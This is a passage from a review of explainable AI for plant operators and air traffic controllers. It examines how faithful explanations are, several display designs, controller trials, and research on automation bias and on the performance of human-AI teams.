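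The result of a removal test depends heavily on what replaces the removed parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested six explanations of a model that classifies breast scans. They removed parts of each image in order of importance and measured how much of the model's confidence remained, so a lower score was better. When they painted the parts an extreme black, the explanations looked no better than chance, scoring between 0.346 and 0.358 against 0.355 for a random order. When they removed the same parts from the model's calculation altogether, all six explanations did better than the random order, scoring between 0.336 and 0.417 against 0.512.

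*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) explains that deleting part of an input may lower a prediction either because the deleted content mattered or because the altered input looks like nothing in the training data. Some researchers retrain the model on altered inputs to separate the two effects, but they are then testing a different model. Others fill the gap with realistic content. In a plant, that means replacing a reading with a value that fits the other readings rather than with zero.

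Plants also have many sensors that carry much the same information. If the cooling flow falls, several temperatures soon rise, so the model may reach nearly the same prediction without the flow reading, even if it had relied on that reading. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

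### From a faithful explanation to a useful one

An explanation that lists sensor codes with scores to two decimal places may accurately reflect how the system reached its output and still be meaningless to the operator. Even operators who understand an explanation need something to check it against, such as a second thermometer or a trend, before they can use it to find an error.

Agarwal and colleagues tried out a display with two analysts who monitor equipment and recommend maintenance at nuclear plants. It showed the model's diagnosis, its confidence, the main readings and a ranking of their importance. Each analyst looked at six cases, three of which had a diagnosis of fouling, and decided whether to recommend cleaning or wait for more information. Only one analyst recommended cleaning, and in only one case.

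The analysts could follow how the model had reached its diagnosis, but this did not persuade them. They became more sceptical when motor temperatures ranked highly, because they considered those readings useless for diagnosing fouling. Their scepticism may have been justified for the bearing temperature that varies with the seasons. They also wanted to see how the readings had changed over time. The trial had only two participants and no correct answers to score them against, so it cannot show whether the ranking helped them spot bad advice or made them reject good advice.

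Shin and Lee, in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, use a second model for some of this checking. It uses the relevance scores behind a nuclear diagnosis to assess whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. The operator does not have to interpret the scores, but must then decide how far to trust the second model.

### Fitting attributions to the plant

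In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) fit the explanation to what nuclear operators already know. Their neural network takes 391 readings from 30 systems in a simulated plant and distinguishes normal operation from 15 faults. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network and gives each reading a relevance score. When the scores are drawn directly on a map of the plant, some appear on systems with no clear connection to the fault.

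Shin and colleagues remove these using multilevel flow modelling, which represents a plant as flows of mass and energy between its parts. The software enters the diagnosed fault into the flow model and traces the paths along which its effects could spread. For each path, it adds up the highest relevance score at each component. It keeps the path with the highest total and leaves out every component not on it. The operator sees the remaining components as red marks on the plant map, larger for higher scores, and can select one to see its trends.

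For a leaking steam generator tube, the original scores pointed to the steam generator, a feedwater heater and the essential service water system. After filtering, the pressurizer replaced the service water system. Shin and colleagues count this as a success because showing the service water system would only have confused operators.

But filtering can make an explanation easier to understand by making it less faithful. If the network did rely on service water readings, it may have learned a coincidence in the training data, and filtering out those readings hides this clue from the operator. The filter also starts from the network's diagnosis, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the software will look for a path that fits the wrong fault and show the operator a physically sensible explanation for it. One remedy would be to list the discarded systems separately when their scores are high.

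Shin and colleagues ran deletion tests on the original scores, before filtering, by replacing readings with their normal values at the same moment in the simulation. Their method scored 9.38 and two alternatives scored 9.60 and 9.96, where lower is better. A score of 10 would apparently mean no loss of performance, so the network still did well without its ten most relevant readings, probably because the remaining readings carried similar information. These tests provide little evidence about the explanation shown on the map. No operators took part, and Shin and colleagues leave a usability evaluation to future work.

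### Showing the safe options

A designer can also base a display on the system the operator controls rather than on the model's reasoning. Ecological interface design takes this approach. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced it around 1990 to make the limits and relationships in a complex system directly visible. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) traces the method's spread from process control to vehicles and air traffic.

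Designers first describe the system at five levels, from its overall purpose, through physical laws and processes, to individual components and their location and condition. For anything described at one level, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how it works. For example, a reactor display could show the heat the reaction produces beside the heat the cooling removes, with a link to the pump and valves responsible. An operator could then see an imbalance developing and trace it to a component.

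In air traffic control, this approach led to the solution-space diagram, which shows the headings and speeds that would keep an aircraft safe. Controllers usually keep aircraft at the same height at least five nautical miles apart. From the selected aircraft, the software draws a cone that just touches a circle of that radius around another aircraft. If the other aircraft is *d* miles away, the angle θ between the centre of the cone and its edge is given by:

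sin θ = 5 / *d*

θ is 14.5 degrees at 20 miles and 7.2 degrees at 40 miles, so closer aircraft block more of the options. Because the cone contains the unsafe directions of movement relative to the other aircraft, the software shifts it by that aircraft's velocity to show which headings and speeds the controller must not assign. It repeats this for every nearby aircraft, and any unshaded combination of heading and speed within the controlled aircraft's speed range is safe.

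*Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes two related displays. One marks the conflict zones along an aircraft's planned route, and the other marks where the controller could safely place an extra turning point.

A controller can use the diagram to check advice without knowing how the system produced it. If the recommended heading lies in a shaded zone, it is unsafe. The diagram doesn't show why an algorithm preferred one safe heading to another, and it is only as accurate as its data. The positions that aircraft broadcast can be wrong by as much as 7.5 miles, which can shift a zone and leave a gap that looks safe but isn't. One prototype makes such errors easier to notice by highlighting the matching aircraft on the radar screen when the controller clicks on a zone. If the zone doesn't point towards that aircraft, something is wrong with the data. *Ecological interface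 design* (2017) reports a simulation in which 16 university students and staff used the diagram to judge automated advice. They knew the diagram well, but none had worked as a controller.

Solution-space displays have advanced further into operational use than the attribution displays described here. The Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, introduced one in 2024. Its introduction is good evidence that such a display can fit into real work, but not that it improves decisions. Zou and colleagues report that earlier studies found these displays effective in supporting controllers, but that the displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often do not lead to the best solution.

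Zou and colleagues' algorithm searches the safe regions for an efficient route with several turns. In a simulated Dutch sector, the fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds on average, quick enough for a controller to try alternatives without waiting. Anyone can trace its search step by step, which makes it interpretable in the technical sense. Zou and colleagues distinguish this from whether controllers understand the algorithm, which they did not test.

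*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a display that shows even less by default. It lists the planned route of every aircraft, the instructions ready to issue and any conflicts, and shows the reasoning behind a decision only when controllers ask for it. This keeps the screen clear and lets controllers check whether a plan is safe, though they may not think to ask about a plan that looks reasonable but rests on a mistake. The designers have built prototypes of the default display and the reasoning view but have not yet evaluated them with controllers.

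## What explanations did for air traffic controllers

Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same height towards the same crossing point. Each is 40 nautical miles away and covers eight miles a minute, so they will meet in five minutes unless a controller intervenes. The controller could turn one aircraft so that it passes behind the other. A small turn adds little to the flight but may leave the aircraft only six miles apart at their closest, just above the usual minimum of five. A larger turn might leave ten miles between them but would lengthen the route more. Both turns are safe, and controllers differ over which they prefer.

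Several research projects have built systems that recommend such a turn and tested them with professional controllers. These controllers know their work far better than most participants in research on explanations do, but their decisions are harder to score. A conflict has several acceptable solutions, so researchers can't judge a decision just by whether the controller accepted the system's advice.

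### Advice in the controller's own style

A controller may need no explanation for advice that matches what they were about to do. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, use the term strategic conformance for how closely a system's problem-solving matches the individual's, in both the solution and the reasoning behind it. An earlier project, MUFASA, tested the idea by showing 16 controllers replays of their own past solutions, presented as the system's advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often, and responded to it faster, than advice in a different style. But they still rejected their own solutions 25% of the time.

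To find out why, Westin and colleagues had 14 Swedish controllers solve the same right-angle conflict four times. The controllers' consistency depended on how "the same solution" was defined. For example, a controller might always turn one aircraft to pass behind the other, but vary which aircraft they turn. A system that copied only the choice of aircraft would miss that habit, so its "personal" advice would not seem personal to the controller.

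Nine of the 14 participants were trainees, who then received advice based on either their own style or a colleague's. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in the colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also used two versions of the solution-space diagram, which marks unsafe headings and speeds. They found that the fuller version better helped them understand why the system had suggested a turn, but they accepted advice equally often with both.

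The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, and some participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the advice would always solve the conflict, so accepting it carried little risk.

### Three sources of advice and three displays

MAHALO, an EU-funded project that ended in 2022, varied the style of the advice and the amount of information shown with it. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers and analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). Average experience was 21.3 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

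Each controller first solved six conflicts unaided, six times each. The researchers planned to train a neural network on each person's solutions, but there was too little data to learn an individual style. Instead, they looked for patterns in each controller's repeated solutions and based the personal advice on them. The group advice came from a network trained on many controllers' solutions. The third kind of advice came from an optimiser that searched for turns that kept aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes, regardless of the controllers' habits.

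Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned and supervised a system that handled routine traffic and recommended a heading for each conflict. The simplest display showed only that heading, as a line on the radar screen. The second added the solution-space diagram. The third included the diagram and a written explanation, which gave details such as the system's target distance between the aircraft. Each controller completed all nine combinations of source and display in two conflicts. The aircraft converged at 68 degrees in conflict A and 134 degrees in conflict B.

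Controllers could accept the suggested heading, alter it or change the aircraft's altitude instead. The simulation then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it. They rated workload at the end of each run. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

| Measure | Italy, A | Italy, B | Sweden, A | Sweden, B |
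|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | F(2,34) = 8.68, p = 0.003 | Not significant | F(1.82,23.62) = 14.50, p < 0.001 | F(2,26) = 20.02, p < 0.001 |
| Workload | Not significant | F(2,34) = 3.43, p = 0.044 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Response time | Not significant | Not significant | F(2,26) = 6.43, p = 0.005 | Not significant |
| Acceptance | χ²(8) = 25.49, p = 0.001 | Not significant | χ²(8) = 30.17, p < 0.001 | χ²(8) = 21.67, p = 0.006 |
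| Understanding | Not significant | Not significant | χ²(8) = 36.72, p < 0.001 | χ²(8) = 24.53, p = 0.002 |

The first three rows compare the three sources of advice. The last two rows compare all nine combinations of source and display at once, so a significant result there doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

Westin and colleagues found no overall difference between the three displays (no main effect of transparency). This result is less certain for acceptance and understanding than for the other measures, because the follow-up tests they report for those two compare sources of advice, not displays.

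The source of the advice mattered, but no source was always best, according to *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project on CORDIS (ATM stands for air traffic management). In conflict A, Italian controllers agreed most with the optimiser's advice. They changed the resulting distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for personal advice. Swedish controllers agreed least with the group's advice in conflict A and least with the optimiser's in conflict B.

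The similarity ratings help explain these seemingly inconsistent results. In Italy's conflict A, controllers rated the optimiser's advice as closer to their own solution than the advice the researchers had labelled "personal". Controllers in Sweden also gave the highest similarity ratings to the sources they agreed with most. Controllers therefore responded better to advice that resembled their own solutions, but the "personal" label did not always identify that advice. This evidence is limited because the same person gave both ratings at the same moment, and someone who likes a solution may easily believe they would have thought of it.

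The source of the advice had less effect on workload and response time. In conflict B in Italy, controllers rated their workload higher the further the advice was from their own style, but even the largest difference, between personal advice and the optimiser's, was not significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.072). In conflict A in Sweden, controllers responded faster to personal advice than to the group's (p = 0.003).

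Acceptance rates in this experiment don't measure accuracy, because Westin and colleagues did not score whether the final solutions were safer or more efficient. Acceptance rates also depend on what the interface allows. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, reports that outright rejection was rare in the first (Italian) simulation, but according to the later paper, only the Swedish interface had a reject option.

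### What the extra information changed

In Italy's conflict B, the effect of transparency depended on the source of the advice (F(4,68) = 3.57, p = 0.011). As the display showed more information, controllers agreed more with the group's advice and less with personal advice and the optimiser's. The extra information was mostly about the system's target distance. Controllers could compare this with the distance they preferred, and Westin and colleagues suggest that they agreed less when the two differed widely.

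The researchers split the controllers at each site into halves by how close their usual separation distance was to the optimiser's. In Italy's conflict B, with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles (p < 0.001). The closer half also accepted the advice more readily (p = 0.014).

The split involved 84 comparisons (seven measures, three displays and four combinations of site and conflict), of which about four would be significant by chance. Eleven were significant, and ten of those favoured the closer half, so preferred distance probably matters. The claim that transparency strengthens the influence of preferred distance has less support. Four of the eleven differences appeared when the display showed only the heading, and the study did not test whether the gap between the halves grew as the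 display showed more.

CORDIS argues through a thought experiment that showing a system's reasoning should lower acceptance of poor advice and raise acceptance of good advice. An experiment that mixes the two could therefore find no overall effect even though the display was working as intended. But in MAHALO, the advice that controllers marked down was not known to be poor. A controller who widens a safe gap of 6.6 miles to nine has understood the advice and applied a preference rather than caught an error.

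A simpler reason for the lack of effect is that these controllers had little left to understand. In both Swedish conflicts, the middle half of the ratings for personal advice with no added information lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. The controllers had also already solved the same two-aircraft conflict six times, though the researchers could disguise repeats by rotating the sector.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude from MAHALO that a system that does the right thing doesn't need to be transparent. This doesn't follow from the experiment, because the closest it came to a "right" recommendation was one that matched the controller's own preference. A recommendation can match that preference and still be wrong, and in a control room the operator has to find out whether it is.

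### A heatmap of possible routes

Another EU-funded project, ARTIMATION, tested explanations that showed the alternatives the system had considered. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues describe a trial with 11 experts and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse (the abstract reverses the two numbers). Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave for their first control centre.

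The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of routes and scores each on its conflicts, length and number of turns. It keeps mostly the best sets, then alters and combines them to produce new ones. Participants saw the result in three forms:

- The bare solution showed the recommended routes, the order of the turns and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heatmap added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where routes came within seven miles of another aircraft.
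- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and what the controller would have to do after a delay.

Like the solution-space diagram, the heatmap shows safe and unsafe options, but it covers only routes the algorithm tried, so an area without green may be unexplored rather than unsafe.

For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic, then studied the advice for up to a minute, drew their own solution and answered questions. They had no other aircraft to manage while they read. Even so, the explanations did not improve their 1-to-5 ratings of how well they understood the advice.

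| Statement | Conflict | Bare solution | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The paper does not state whose answers these averages cover. An explanation should affect the second statement most, but scores for that statement barely changed. When the researchers combined the scores for both statements, participants understood the bare solution significantly better than the storyboard (p = 0.030).

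### Two accounts of the same trial

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, report what appears to be the same trial, with the same numbers of experts and students, but compare only the bare solution and the heatmap. Their main result is that workload, as measured by EEG, was lower with the heatmap (F(1,19) = 5.221, p = 0.034). The difference was about the same for experts and students. The choice of display accounted for less than 2% of the total variation in the workload index, and most of the variation came from differences between people.

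Many participants, however, had told the researchers that checking a more detailed explanation would take longer and could raise their workload during real operations. Both this and the EEG result could be true, since the EEG covered a quiet minute with a single conflict. The heatmap may have made the solution easier to check, or participants may have looked at the colours and stopped working the problem out for themselves. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors, so they cannot tell which happened.

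The two papers also differ on which display participants preferred. Both combine ratings of the same two statements, about wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface. Hurter and colleagues found that the bare solution scored significantly higher than the heatmap (p = 0.033). Cartocci and colleagues report the reverse, with participants more willing to use the heatmap (F(1,19) = 4.453, p = 0.048).

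The two results can't both be right if they use the same answers. An F test shows that two averages differ but not which is higher, and the text of the 2026 paper doesn't give the averages, so it may have reported the direction wrongly. The interviews support the earlier paper. All 11 experts preferred the bare solution, which had no explanation, mainly because it was simple and let them decide faster, although one also liked the idea of the heatmap. The students praised the heatmap's appearance, but for future use six of the ten favoured the bare solution, three the heatmap and one the storyboard. In total, 17 of the 21 participants favoured the bare solution. The 2026 paper reports the experts' preference in its summary of the interviews, but its conclusions emphasise the heatmap's benefits.

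### Experts and students

Students were more willing than experts to use the AI (F(1,19) = 13.210, p = 0.002) and expected it to help their work more (F(1,19) = 16.030, p < 0.001), whichever display they used. In interviews, experts tended to treat their own solution as the standard for judging the AI's, while students treated the two as equals. Students were also more likely to doubt their own solution when the AI's differed. This openness could help them learn, but it could also lead them to over-rely on the AI when it is wrong.

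It is unclear whether expertise changes the effect of an explanation. Hurter and colleagues found that experts rated the bare solution as significantly more acceptable than the heatmap (p = 0.021), while students' ratings of the displays did not differ significantly. That doesn't prove that the two groups differ from each other. Cartocci and colleagues tested this directly and found no significant interaction between display and expertise for workload (p = 0.939), willingness to use the system (p = 0.427) or expected help with work (p = 0.568), but with only 21 people, they could easily have missed one.

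Age may also explain part of the gap in attitudes, since the experts averaged 41 and the students 22. In the Swedish study that followed MUFASA, experienced controllers accepted 95% of suggestions and trainees accepted 72%, so experience does not always make controllers more resistant to advice.

### When controllers want a reason

For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries before designing any display. The researchers described a busy sector in which an AI system recommends turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then asked whether the controller would need an explanation for each of 11 possible purposes. The table shows six of these purposes.

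| Purpose or situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts received different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Agreeing with the advice | None, though one wanted it available on request |

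The controllers also ranked the purposes by importance. Checking that the advice was safe came first, and reports and discussions with supervisors came last, even though nearly everyone wanted an explanation for them. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), which is unsurprising with eight people. Several controllers wanted explanations of safety too, but stressed that they have little time to read during live traffic. For use in live traffic, they suggested a few keywords or a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant aircraft, with fuller detail available for later review.

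Hurter and colleagues likewise recommend leaving out explanations when controllers must decide very quickly, and using them in training, planning and reviews of unexpected behaviour. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a replay tool for such reviews that lets instructors and controllers step through each conflict and see why the system chose its solution.

Controllers stated these preferences about an imagined system, and following them completely would be risky. They saw least need for an explanation when they agreed with the advice, but showing explanations only after a disagreement would not help controllers catch errors that they and the system both make.

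### Why the results differ

MAHALO found no overall benefit from transparency, while ARTIMATION found lower workload with a heatmap. Expertise is unlikely to explain this difference, because the heatmap's effect on workload was nearly the same for experts and students. The displays don't obviously explain it either, since both studies added a picture of safe and unsafe options.

Controllers in MAHALO rated their own workload after running a simulated sector, whereas ARTIMATION used EEG to record brain activity while people studied one conflict. Ratings and EEG often give different results even within one experiment, so these two findings do not contradict each other.

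Chance is at least as likely an explanation. Cartocci and colleagues tested whether the heatmap affected four outcomes. A common correction for four tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, so their workload result (p = 0.034) would no longer be significant. MAHALO, with 18 people in one analysis and 14 in the other, may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Both trials are too small to establish whether showing the alternatives makes controllers' work easier.

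The advice was also seldom wrong, if ever, and a larger sample would not fix that limitation. The papers on MAHALO and ARTIMATION describe no deliberately unsafe recommendations. Explanations may matter most when they reveal that the system has misread the traffic, and controllers who receive only workable advice cannot benefit from them in this way. These experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that explanations do little to make experienced controllers accept sound advice in simple conflicts, but they provide almost no evidence on whether explanations help controllers reject bad advice.

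In a small British study, controllers thought aloud while they watched two AI agents run a simulated sector (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*). One agent, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, plans routes for many aircraft together. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

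Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers considered the 12-knot difference in speed negligible. They were also baffled that Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Their trust fell as they watched an agent repeat a mistake. Falcon's full plans showed more, but one controller called them "a lot to interpret".

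The findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or how many faults they missed, and nobody watched the agents without the extra information. Controllers could probably have spotted the unnecessary headings from the radar screen alone. Hawk's misplaced reaction to the slower aircraft is better evidence that the display helped, because without the marking the controllers could not have known which aircraft Hawk was reacting to.

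## Why operators accept wrong advice

The controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon only had to look for faults. An operator on shift also has other alarms to deal with, and checking a suggestion takes time away from those alarms.

Researchers use two terms for what can go wrong, which describe operators' behaviour but do not explain it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Complacency is monitoring a system too little because it has worked well so far. In the reactor example, an operator with automation bias accepts a diagnosis of a faulty thermometer even though the flow reading shows that the cooling has failed. A complacent operator never looks at the flow reading, because the system has raised no alarm.

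### Checking costs more than accepting

People may accept wrong advice because checking it seems not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice of this kind. They describe the trade-off in words, but a simple inequality expresses the same idea. Checking pays if

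p × r × L > C

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *r* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and C is the cost of checking. In a hypothetical case, 10% of suggestions are wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, and each error causes a loss of 100 units. A check then prevents an average loss of 5 units, so an operator should check if C is 3 units but not if C is 8.

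Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 lay people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong suggestions as often as people who saw only the suggestion. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-reliance. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to understand, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. The reported sample sizes (340, 340, 286, 114 and 76) add up to 1,156, not 731, so some people's data must count more than once and the results are not five independent confirmations.

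Many earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't make the AI's advice much easier to check. In one of them, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photo, and the AI explained its own estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list takes about as much work as estimating the calories without the AI.

### Advice that arrives first

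After seeing an early suggestion, operators may also look for evidence that supports it and give less weight to the rest. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

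The AI's accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

In the last block, every AI suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a wrong answer meant agreeing with the AI. People who saw the advice first agreed with it in 35% of cases, compared with 48% for those who judged first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the opposite. The groups changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the averages and spreads for the last block give a *t* value of only about 1.7, so the gap in that block alone could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that seeing advice first leads people to accept wrong advice, but it doesn't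 show that judging first does harm either.

The accuracy of participants' first answers, given before they saw any advice, stayed about the same throughout the session. From the second block on, people with advice did worse than this baseline, so inability to do the task doesn't explain their errors either. Some of those who answered first must have given up correct answers.

### A record of being right

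Checking a system's suggestions is worth less when the system has a better record. If the share of wrong suggestions in the invented example falls from 10% to 2%, the value of a check falls from 5 units to 1, and skipping it is reasonable on average. Skipping checks becomes dangerous when the system is wrong far more often than usual, as it may be during a start-up.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

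| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by 37 percentage points. The participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, so the result is more worrying for control rooms than similar results with lay people. However, everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from that good record.

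People may also fail to notice when a reliable AI becomes less reliable. After the heart-sound experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did when the researchers asked about it directly. Participants became less confident in their own answers as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI, which the instructions had described as 96% accurate.

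### Explanations as a sign of competence

An operator who has no time to examine an explanation may still take its presence as evidence that the system is competent. In *Designing for Confidence*, Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022) showed 206 people, most without AI expertise, a series of images that an AI had classified. A cloud of points, a heatmap or an outline marked the parts of each image that had most influenced the classification. The researchers spread the AI's mistakes evenly across the three forms, but participants were more confident in the AI when the marked areas had less clearly defined shapes. The look of an explanation can therefore change people's trust in an AI even when its accuracy stays the same. The experiment did not measure whether people also accepted more errors.

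Vasconcelos and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In these experiments, explanations seemed to make people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation can also mislead when the advice is correct. *Don’t be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment in which 160 people worked with an AI that sometimes gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations lowered the joint performance of the person and the AI, and left people with a poorer understanding of how to do the task once the AI was removed. An operator could similarly learn a false rule about the plant from an incorrect explanation of a correct diagnosis.

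### When more automation makes failures worse

Whether operators accept wrong advice also depends on how much work the system takes over, which researchers call its degree of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates this with alarms. A master alarm indicates only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree of automation, and one that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

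In a meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. For each outcome, they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1 that is positive if the outcome rises with the degree of automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
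| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload trend was not statistically significant. The values also do not measure the size of the effects, because the analysis ranked conditions only by whether they differed significantly.

The trade-off was strongest where automation went from analysing information to recommending or taking an action. In the six experiments that included this change, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure, although the second figure seems to come from only two of them. A likely reason is that people have to keep track of the situation when they choose an action themselves. This fits the formaldehyde experiment, in which participants with the recommendation panel were worse at explaining what would happen next.

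Researchers disagree about whether the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four show no consistent trade-off. But only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure. It found no effect in either direction, and one experiment is too little evidence to settle the question.

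In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The crews carried out procedures with different amounts of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found none of the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

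In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the meta-analysis, which some of them had written. Their best objection is that a valve in the plant failed but the support system never did, and a working aid ought to help operators handle a valve failure. They add that the study had only eight crews per condition, did not measure routine performance and assessed awareness by asking which readings were important instead of what the readings were. The operators also reported more trouble staying involved as the automation increased. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reply and keep their sceptical conclusion.

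The nuclear study is good evidence that more automation doesn't necessarily harm licensed operators when it works. The study doesn't show what they do when the automation gives wrong advice.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control task in which a simpler aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. Reliable highlighting could help people detect a failure of the more advanced automation. When the highlighting failed too, more people missed the advanced automation's failure, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. In a plant, two aids that use the same faulty sensor could fail together.

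### When the pair beats the better of the two

Accepting some wrong advice may be tolerable if people still do better with the system than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

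The result of combining people and AI depended on which performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Decisions between fixed options showed an average loss of 0.27, while tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19 that could be due to chance.

Two tasks from one experiment, with the same interface and equally accurate AI, show the difference. The last column is a rough upper limit on the pair's accuracy, calculated for this report by assuming that the person and the AI make errors independently and that the pair is right whenever either of them is.

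| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The bird result fits this, because people came close to the ceiling. But people who are weak at a task also have fewer correct answers to contribute, so the pair has less room to improve on the AI. Professionals can fall short too. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites studies in which both novice and expert baggage screeners were often less accurate with AI than the AI alone.

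On average, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Results varied so much between experiments that these averages could hide designs that help and designs that harm. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that feedback might explain some of this variation. When people saw explanations but were never told the right answers, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were also told the right answer after each case, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better.

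That second estimate comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the ones that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. The pattern is still plausible, because people can't learn which explanations accompany errors if nobody tells them when the system was wrong.

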